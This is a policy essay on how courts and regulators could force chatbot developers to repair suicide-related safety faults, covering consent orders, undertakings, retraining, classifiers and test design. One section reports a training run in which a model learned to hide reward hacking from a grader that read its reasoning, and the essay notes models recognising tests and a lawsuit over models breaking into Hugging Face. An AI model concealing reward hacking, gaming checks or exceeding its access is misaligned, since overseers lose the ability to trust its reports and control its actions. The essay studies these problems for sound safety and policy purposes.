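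A royal commission on misconduct in banking was much harsher. Its head, the former judge Kenneth Hayne, wrote in 2018 that misconduct often led to little more than an apology, a slow repayment programme and a long negotiation with ASIC. In his final report, Hayne told ASIC to start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences. The commission looked for misconduct, so its findings can't show how often undertakings work, but they give a good idea of what happens when companies expect a regulator to always settle.

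Workplace safety is the closest Australian comparison, because the cases often involve serious injuries. Under a model law that most states have adopted, an employer accused of a safety offence can offer an undertaking instead of facing prosecution. The employer typically promises to improve its own site and to pay for something that benefits the industry or the public, such as training. Breaking the undertaking is an offence, and the model law originally set the maximum fine for a company at $250,000. Richard Johnstone and Michelle King, who studied an earlier Queensland scheme in 2008, argued that undertakings could lead employers to manage safety systematically, whereas a fine just punishes one lapse. Good evidence that undertakings reduced injuries is harder to find.

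The model law does not allow undertakings for its most serious offence, recklessly exposing someone to a risk of death or serious injury. After four people died on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park and two workers died at a Brisbane racecourse, Queensland went further in 2017 and stopped its regulator from accepting undertakings for offences that involved a death. The case for such a ban is strong, because if a company can avoid prosecution by spending money on safety, the victim's family may never hear the evidence, and a rich company can treat the death as a cost.

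Copying the Queensland rule for AI would have a serious drawback, though. When scaffolding collapses, the regulator can close the site during the prosecution, but a faulty chatbot may go on talking to millions of people. It would be better to let a regulator accept an immediate promise to repair the fault while keeping its right to prosecute. The developer would have less reason to agree because it could still be prosecuted, but it might want to show a court that it had acted promptly.

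### Facebook's two orders

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of repeatedly making information public after telling users they could keep it private. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required it to get their consent before overriding their settings. It also required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

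The accounting firm PwC, which did the assessments, reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on tens of millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The assessment had relied too heavily on Facebook's own account of its controls. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order in several ways, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had ever obtained.

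The 2019 order made the outside checks tougher by requiring the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said. It also created a privacy committee of independent directors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025) quotes the FTC's majority as wanting to limit Mark Zuckerberg's power "to make privacy decisions unilaterally". Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it did not change Facebook's business model. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, now called Meta, had also violated the new order. Meta disputed this.

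Consent orders can be useful. Without its 2012 order against Facebook, the FTC could not have obtained anything like $5 billion. But the FTC took seven years to punish the breach, and in the meantime the outside assessor had given Facebook a clean report. Google also paid $22.5 million in 2012, and Twitter $150 million in 2022, for breaking earlier FTC orders.

An assessor who only reads a developer's safety policy would be easy to satisfy. A more promising precedent for AI is the FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that this order requires annual accuracy tests. A chatbot test would be harder to design, since a good answer to someone in distress is less clear-cut than a correct match between two faces, but it would require someone to examine what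 the system did.

### Cruise: a consent order about an incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

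A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Staff had tried to show officials a video of the crash without explaining it, although a bad internet connection interrupted at least one showing. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

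The consent order came almost a year later, in September 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, write a plan for better reporting, give NHTSA regular data on its fleet and traffic violations, and meet the agency every quarter. The order was to last two years, with an option for a third. In November the company admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

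Ten weeks after the consent order, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and absorbed what was left of Cruise into its own work on driver assistance. That left hardly any time to find out whether the order would have made Cruise report more honestly. The penalty was trivial for a business that had cost General Motors billions of dollars. Losing the permits mattered far more, because Cruise could no longer run driverless taxis in its home city.

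The case also shows how narrow a consent order can be, since this one dealt with reporting and left the repair of the car's software to the recall. An AI developer could face a similar order if it sent a regulator a transcript but omitted its own system's warnings about the user, though only if a reporting duty applied to it. Such an order might improve the developer's reports without changing the model.

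### Tesla: did the repair work?

Tesla's recall of its Autopilot software is the best example so far of a regulator getting a company to change its software after deaths and then checking the result. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla should have foreseen, mostly by not paying attention.

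Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars, almost every one it had sold in the United States. A recall isn't formally an undertaking, but it often results from the same sort of negotiation, and it binds the company because a carmaker that declares a safety defect must by law repair it free of charge. Tesla made the repair remotely, with a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended drivers from the steering feature if they repeatedly ignored the warnings.

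In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and immediately opened another into whether the repair was good enough. The agency had found 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its own early tests of the new software had raised concerns. Part of the repair worked only if the owner switched it on, and drivers could easily switch it off. The second investigation was still open in late 2025. In early 2026, soon after a California judge had found its marketing deceptive, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States, but older cars that have it are still on the road.

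Twenty crashes in a few months among two million cars do not show that the update failed. It might have prevented many others, and to compare crash rates, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. Even so, the agency went back to check whether the change worked, which coroners do not do and the Meta consent judgment may not guarantee.

A regulator could similarly test the old and new versions of a chatbot side by side if the developer kept the old one, but it couldn't as easily look for fatal incidents after the update. The recall also suggests that regulators should be wary of protections that users have to switch on, such as ChatGPT's parental controls.

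### The nearest that chatbot developers have come

In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and said that its safeguards had not worked. They had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business, and both states supervise the non-profit that controls it. On 27 October California agreed not to object to the restructuring, and in return OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

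OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general is the closest thing to an enforceable undertaking from a chatbot developer. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can stop the release of a model, even if its risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds.

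But the agreement concerns the restructuring and mentions no death. Under its one clause about young users, OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The clause sets no standard, deadline or test, so almost any measure would satisfy it. Other clauses are much more precise. For instance, OpenAI's non-profit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, and must pay for outside experts to help the state review it. The state could have asked for the same notice before OpenAI weakened a suicide safeguard, and for the same experts to test the new version.

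Delaware obtained similar commitments, according to Delaware News (2025). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance with its commitments to both states. It found some evidence that the safety committee had used its powers, as the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in court that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. But OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the non-profit's board, with about two months left to do so, and the coalition found no sign that the committee had its own staff. The coalition's more basic complaint was that too little information is public for an outsider to work out an implementation rate, which is hard to dismiss even though the coalition is not neutral.

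The agreement didn't protect OpenAI from being sued, and expressly left other litigation unaffected. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which allow penalties and injunctions that the agreement doesn't mention.

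OpenAI has also made promises to Canadian regulators, including some after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and a separate set after a privacy investigation. In the privacy case, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the company committed to several improvements within six months and to quarterly reports until it had finished. It had already begun to filter personal information out of its training data and had retired its older models. This is a rare case of a developer changing how it trains its models during a regulator's investigation, though the *Backgrounder* does not establish that the investigation caused the change. The *Backgrounder* also mentions no compliance agreement, so these promises may be harder to enforce than their deadlines suggest.

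In 2025 the FTC opened a study of companion chatbots, but commissioner Mark Meador said it did not serve "a specific law enforcement purpose" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Several states also began investigating Character.AI after the wrongful-death lawsuit over Sewell Setzer, but the company went bankrupt before reaching any known agreement with them.

### When a voluntary commitment goes up for sale

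Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s was one of the strictest steps any chatbot company had taken. The company called it "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*) and said it was responding to regulators' feedback (Hersey and Whitford, 2025, *Character.AI to stop children from chatting with bots after regulatory feedback*). But no regulator made the company sign anything, so the ban remained voluntary.

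In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put its platform up for sale. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the limits for minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set out nine conditions for a sale, but the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

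Oregon then secured a partial safeguard, a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' data, as Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. It covered private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the proposed contract did not require this buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

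Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. This is a real concession, but it doesn't stop the buyer from letting teenagers sign up again. The buyer also says it is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety standards, which is another voluntary commitment. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, and could still attach conditions.

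An enforceable undertaking signed after Setzer's death would have strengthened the states' position, though not necessarily secured it. American settlements often bind whoever takes over the business, but a bankruptcy court can free a buyer from many of the seller's obligations. A regulator drafting an undertaking for a young AI company should state that it applies to any new owner and expect to defend that clause in court.

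Voluntary commitments still have some value. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on AI safety promises they had made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. A company that advertises a safeguard but doesn't provide it also risks a claim for deceiving consumers, though it can usually avoid that risk by openly withdrawing the promise.

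### Are these agreements too lenient?

Agreements can take longer than their supporters suggest. Tesla's recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation, and New Mexico took only four months longer to get its order against Meta. Cruise's consent order took a year, even though the main facts were clear within weeks. Much of the delay comes from the investigation, which a regulator needs whether or not the case goes to trial.

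Their flexibility is a more convincing advantage. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler signed a consent order with NHTSA over its poor handling of recalls, and accepted an independent monitor. The agency then noticed that the company had been under-reporting deaths and injuries. By December the two sides had amended the order to add a $70 million penalty, without starting a new case. An AI developer's safeguards may need rewriting with every new model, so an agreement that both sides can revise in a few months would be useful.

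Some negotiated agreements have been lenient, as critics charge. Cruise paid less than many companies spend on lawyers, and Hayne found that Australian banks treated negotiation as routine. But an agreement should be compared with what the regulator could have won in court. In 2012 the FTC could not fine Facebook for a first offence, so the FTC probably gained more from the order than it would have from winning at trial. Negotiated agreements can also be expensive for companies. Meta's consent judgment and a separate agreement with Texas could cost it about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

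Secrecy seems the more serious objection. When California settled with OpenAI, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered and that OpenAI had not responded to a request for details. Britain's privacy regulator provisionally objected to Snapchat's chatbot but changed its view after talks with its maker, Snap. Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI* quotes one of the firm's lawyers praising Snap's constructive approach. Snap may have had the better argument, but unless a regulator publishes its reasons in detail, outsiders can't tell whether a company answered the concerns or wore the regulator down.

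A bereaved family has even less influence over an agreement with a regulator than in a lawsuit, since it isn't a party to the negotiation and may first hear of the deal from a press release. Other regulators could easily improve on this by copying the FTC's 30-day comment period, so that families, engineers and rival companies could point out a vague promise before it became final. Some developers would object that publishing a draft reveals how their safeguards work, but a regulator can withhold those details and still publish what the company must achieve, by what date, and who will test it.

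Publication won't help a regulator that has no leverage. Companies sign undertakings to avoid something worse, and under most of the AI-specific laws in force, a developer does not yet face much of a penalty after a single suicide. For now, regulators have to rely on older consumer and privacy laws, or on occasions when a company needs the state's consent, as OpenAI did for its restructuring.

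## Specifying and testing a change in training or deployment

Somebody has to specify a change, whether it results from a court order, an undertaking or the developer's own decision. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. If an investigation found that this had happened in the weeks before someone's death, a court or regulator could require the developer to retrain the model, test it differently, put new safeguards around it or take it out of service.

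### Retraining the model

The most direct repair is more post-training. Clinicians and the developer's staff describe good and bad replies, and often write ideal ones for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones, which makes similar replies more likely. To repair this fault, the training would need long conversations in which the danger emerges gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes roughly this kind of training, which was meant to make ChatGPT take earlier signs of distress into account when a later request would look harmless on its own.

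Training a chatbot to push back more may make it cold or preachy. Anthropic found this trade-off when it tested whether its Claude models could recover from conversations in which older versions may have been too agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that users could find the pushback excessive.

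If a court orders a developer to make its model more cautious and tests only for that, the model might well refuse harmless questions about suicide, such as those about a bereavement or a novel. The tests should therefore include such questions. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of them, so a model can be careful in a crisis and still answer harmless questions.

Retraining can also fail without anyone noticing, because the model may improve only on conversations like those in its training. Testing long conversations before each release would reveal this, and short tests are a poor substitute. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The longer tests also checked other behavior, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so length alone may not explain the gap. For users, the main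 drawback of such testing is that it delays the new model and any improvements in it.

### Safeguards around the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and switch to another one when a conversation becomes dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to do this by September 2025. The switch happens only if something detects the user's distress, and it brings slower replies and perhaps a sudden change of tone just after the user has confided something painful.

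Warning signs may be scattered over several conversations, so OpenAI developed "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that it keeps for a limited time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without them. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluation, so some may be wrong. Some users will also object to a company keeping such notes.

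Switching models usually depends on a classifier. Classifiers can also block a reply or, on Claude's website, show a banner with helplines. The developer sets their sensitivity. A more sensitive classifier catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are fine. Because suicidal conversations are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones.

Research on detecting misuse gives a rough idea of the numbers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, straight after replying. At a setting that gave false alarms for 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, or 1,500 in a million.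 A suicide classifier with the same accuracy per user would catch 1,170 of them and wrongly flag almost 10,000 other people. That is acceptable if the classifier only displays a helpline number, but if it called the police, about nine in ten of the visits would be mistakes.

People often call for age checks because several of the best-known cases involve teenagers. OpenAI (2025) said it was building a system to predict which users were under 18 and direct them to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults but mostly relies on them to say so, with classifiers that flag anyone who mentions being younger. A stricter system will misjudge some adults, who will then lose features or have to prove their age, and some teenagers will still get around it. Age checks also would not have helped Bowen Wan, who was 31.

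People can also review the conversations that a classifier flags, as OpenAI did in 2025 for threats against others. Doing the same for suicide risk would take a large staff. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 1.35 million people a week. At ten minutes per person, that would take more than 5,600 full-time reviewers, before counting false alarms. Human review is therefore realistic only for the most urgent cases. It also reduces users' privacy, and some may stop confiding in the chatbot without confiding in anyone else.

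OpenAI planned an alternative in which ChatGPT would notify a "trusted contact" whom an adult user had chosen in advance. This avoids sending strangers to the user's home, but people who have hidden their thoughts from everyone they know may not choose anybody. Relatives who are already worried need a way to contact the company directly. Anthropic has internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user or an outsider reports it.

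### Withdrawing or deleting a model

Withdrawing a faulty model immediately stops the fault on the developer's own service, but if the developer has published the model's weights, other people can keep running their copies. Withdrawal can also hurt the users who are most attached to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the old model for paying users within days. A notice period would reduce this harm but leave a dangerous model running for longer. The replacement may have the same fault, so an order to withdraw a model should also require a test of its replacement.

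Some US regulators have gone further and ordered companies to delete models and algorithms. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both companies had allegedly misused the data, so it made sense to take away what they had built with it.

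After a suicide, it is usually better to take the model out of use and make the developer keep a secure copy than to order the deletion of the model or its training data. The complaint is about how the model behaved, and it is very hard to trace a bad reply to particular items in the training data. Deleting those items wouldn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them. The developer would have to retrain it, perhaps from the beginning, at great expense and with no assurance that the new model would be safer. Deleting the model would also destroy evidence, because nobody could test it again.

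The case for removing a reward is stronger, because a developer chooses its rewards and can identify them, unlike the contents of a vast training set. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If an investigation found that a reward of this kind had made a model agree with suicidal users, an order could bar the developer from using it.

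### A feature, a process or a result

Any of these remedies can be written into an order as a feature the product must have, a process the developer must follow or a result it must achieve.

| Requirement | Example | How an outsider could check | How a developer could comply without fixing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A helpline banner appears when a user expresses suicidal intent | Try the product | Add the banner and leave the model's replies as they were |
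| Process | The developer runs an agreed set of long conversations before every release | Inspect the test records | Treat the test as a formality and release the model anyway |
| Result | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations about suicide contain a prohibited reply | Repeat the test, or sample real conversations | Train the model to pass the test |

Features are the easiest changes to enforce, and Adam Raine's parents have mostly asked for features. But a required feature can be present and still be useless. The regulator suspected this of one part of Tesla's Autopilot repair, which drivers had to switch on. A required feature can also become outdated. For example, a rule about when to show a banner might mean little for a chatbot that people mostly talk to aloud.

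Requiring a result lets engineers choose the method, but someone still has to define what counts as a failure. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 replies is meaningless when reviewers disagree about one reply in four, as OpenAI's clinicians did. Such a limit could work for failures that nearly anyone would recognise, such as encouraging suicide or explaining how to do it.

For everything less clear-cut, an order would do better to require a comparison between the old and new versions, so that nobody has to decide what proportion of good replies is enough. The developer would run the agreed conversations on both versions, have clinicians mark the replies without knowing which version produced them, and hold back the new version if it did clearly worse.

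### How many clean tests are enough?

If an order sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the clear-cut failures, a developer's report that its model passed every test is strong evidence of compliance only if there were enough tests.

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that it gets through *n* independent conversations without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, a regulator needs enough conversations without a failure that a model at that limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. With *p* as the limit, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

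Current tests are much smaller than that. In 2025, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on sets of just over 1,000 hard conversations each. Even a perfect score on a representative set of that size would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%, and 0.3% of the 1.35 million people a week in the earlier estimate is about 4,000.

A court order that limited failures to 1 in 10,000 relevant conversations would still allow 135 failures a week, or about 7,000 a year, if each of those people had one such conversation a week. Most people who receive a dangerous reply will not die, and nobody knows how much such a reply raises the risk.

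The order must also specify whether one in 10,000 refers to conversations or to replies. Bowen Wan wrote to ChatGPT some 1,500 times a week. If one reply in 10,000 were bad, someone who wrote that often about a dangerous subject would receive a bad reply about every seven weeks.

If the test allows no failures, a model that meets the order's requirement can easily fail it. A model that fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the rate the order allows, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. The developer would be tempted to repeat the test until the model passed. It would be fairer to allow a failure or two in a larger test and to make the developer report every run. Allowing one failure raises the required number of conversations to about 47,000.

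### Simulated conversations and real ones

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and representative, but simulated conversations may be neither. A developer can generate 30,000 of them by having one AI model play a suicidal user and another grade the replies. If they are all variations on 300 scripts, and the model being tested tends to pass or fail every variation of a script together, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent conversations would. The rule then gives an upper limit of 1%, which is 100 times too high.

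Scripts also miss some of what real users do, such as hinting, changing the subject, joking and coming back three weeks later. Anthropic's simulated conversations, which check whether Claude flatters users or encourages delusions, run to dozens of exchanges, whereas Wan's reportedly ran to thousands. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its instructions, and adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution should apply when a model passes every test in a set about suicide.

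The product under test may differ from the one that people use. OpenAI ran its main tests of hard conversations on Astra without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, and Anthropic tested its 4.5 models without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website. Testing this way is useful because it shows whether the model itself is sound. It probably makes the whole product look worse than it is in some respects, but it can miss problems that come from features such as memory. An order should therefore also require tests of the complete product.

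Real conversations would make better tests, but it is hard to collect them without bias. Anthropic has tested newer models by having them continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that began with older models. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button, which people in despair may not often press. A random sample would avoid that bias, but to find 30,000 people with signs of suicidal planning, a developer would have to search the conversations of about 20 million. In practice, the developer would use a classifier to search, and the sample would leave out anyone it missed.

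Developers need to monitor a model after release, however much they test it beforehand. During limited internal use of an OpenAI model designed to work alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the model before restoring it. An order could require a similar staged release for a chatbot, in which the developer starts with a small share of users and goes back to the old version if failures rise. Those first users would bear more of the risk, so they shouldn't include anyone the developer already knows to be in danger.

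### What developers have measured since 2025

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. By that standard, chatbots have become much safer for suicidal users since 2025.

| Models or update | Test | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August → October 2025 | Hard conversations involving an intention to self-harm | 87.4% → 93.3% acceptable | OpenAI |
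| GPT-5, October 2025 | Hard long conversations | Over 95% reliable | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, May 2026 | Long conversations in which a suicide or self-harm risk emerges gradually | Safe responses up by 50% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | Longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% → 86% appropriate | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | Taking over real conversations from older models | 36% → 91% appropriate | Anthropic |
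| Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | Longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | 64% → 94% appropriate | Anthropic |

The companies that sell the models produced every figure in the table. OpenAI also used AI models to grade the responses in its GPT-5 benchmarks. A rise of 50% is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't give the starting rate. The proportion of safe responses could have gone from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

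Scores from different years may not be comparable either. In the table, Opus 4.5 scores 86% and the later Opus 4.6 scores 64%, but Anthropic had changed how it graded the conversations. *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, attributes that model's improvement to updated graders, so it is unclear how much better its replies were. An order that simply required a score of 90% would become easier or harder to meet every time the developer revised its test.

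Outside testers broadly agree that chatbots have improved. The best evidence so far is an evaluation that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published in August 2026. It covered 77 versions of models from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which should have made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but sometimes still struggled with stories and roleplay about suicide. The evaluation averaged only about 650 conversations per version, far too few to reliably detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

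Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using accounts that represented 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept to this response when they pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media found that Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to help, and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. A model can therefore pass a test for dangerous replies and still respond poorly to a distressed teenager.

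### When a fix hides the problem

A training experiment at Google shows how a developer could satisfy an order and still make matters worse. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, the grading system could see the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. This put pressure on the model not to write about "reward hacking", meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

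During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the grading system couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the drop in the first run probably happened because the grading system could see the reasoning.

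This was one small run and did not involve suicide, but a badly designed order could create the same incentive. Suppose a court counts the replies that a particular classifier flags, and the developer uses that classifier to train the model. The model might learn to avoid the words the classifier recognises while still agreeing with a user that life is hopeless, or to add a helpline number to every reply without changing anything else.

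The best protection is to keep the test separate from the training. OpenAI did something like this when it tested Astra's resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a suicide case, an outside body could write the test conversations, keep them secret and replace some of them every year. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the replies that passed, because a count of flagged replies leaves out any that the classifier missed.

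### Wording that survives the next model

An order that named only GPT-4o would already have been out of date when Adam Raine's parents sued, and OpenAI has released several models since, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI could have complied with such an order by retiring GPT-4o, with no duty to test later models.

Newer models do not always respond more safely to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions released together, had got worse at this in some ways. It addressed the problem mainly by changing the standing instructions on Claude's website, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. The quick fix was sensible, but it may not have protected users of products that other companies build on the same models with their own instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus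 5.5 describes that model's mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

An order could cover successors by applying to "any model or system that the developer makes available through the service, under any name", and to products that other companies build on the model if the developer can set conditions for them. It should treat changes to the standing instructions, the memory features and the classifiers as changes to the product, since each can alter how a chatbot responds to someone in danger. A short test would be enough for small edits, with the full test kept for new models. The developer should be free to make an urgent safety repair before testing it.

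Comparing a new model with an old one takes far fewer conversations than proving that failures are extremely rare. If two versions each do well in about 90% of hard conversations, and each is tested on 1,000 independent ones, their scores will usually be within three percentage points of each other, so a five-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the order requires comparing each model only with the one before, the score could fall by a point or two at every release without anyone being able to prove a decline. The order should also require a comparison with the version in use when it began, which the developer would have to keep working until the order ends.

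## Access to evidence and technical expertise

Nobody can specify a good fix without knowing what went wrong. After a death linked to a chatbot, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, often in another country, and the officials investigating rarely have staff who could interpret it.

### What an investigator needs

Aviation investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the same approach to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data, rewards and standing instructions, are built into the product. Contextual factors, such as an unclear request, come from the particular use. "Cognitive errors", such as overlooking part of a message, are visible mistakes in what the system did, and the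 term does not imply that the system thinks like a person.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user that life is hopeless. The visible mistake might be that it ignored a warning sign from the day before. The context might include months of despairing messages, and an underlying cause in the system might be training that rewarded agreeable replies. An investigator needs different records to test each possibility.

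| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations, with dates and any stored memories | What the person and the chatbot wrote | Developer, sometimes the family |
| Exact model version and log of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault | Developer |
| Standing instructions | Whether the model was following a bad instruction | Developer, or another company that built its product on the model |
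| Safety flags and classifier scores | Whether the system detected the danger | Developer |
| The model's written reasoning, if any | How it seems to have interpreted the message | Developer |
| Staff messages and release decisions | Who knew about the fault or the user, and what they decided | Developer |
| Runtime settings and access to the model | How often the same conversation leads to the same reply | Developer |

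Ezell and colleagues' list covers most of this, but it concentrates on the technical system and has no entry for staff decisions, which could be crucial in a death case. A transcript looks the same whether a classifier missed a message or caught it and nobody acted. The first failure needs a better classifier, and the second may need more reviewers or a different policy. The model's stated reasoning is useful too, though Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model arrived at its answer.

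Some of this evidence may be deleted before anyone asks for it. In 2025 the same researchers reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A family that takes two months to unlock a relative's phone could find that the developer has already deleted the conversations. But making developers keep everything for years would mean storing millions of people's private conversations because of a small number of deaths. The researchers suggest a short default period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigating. This is a reasonable compromise if somebody tells the developer about the death before the conversations are deleted.

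### Why a rerun may give a different answer

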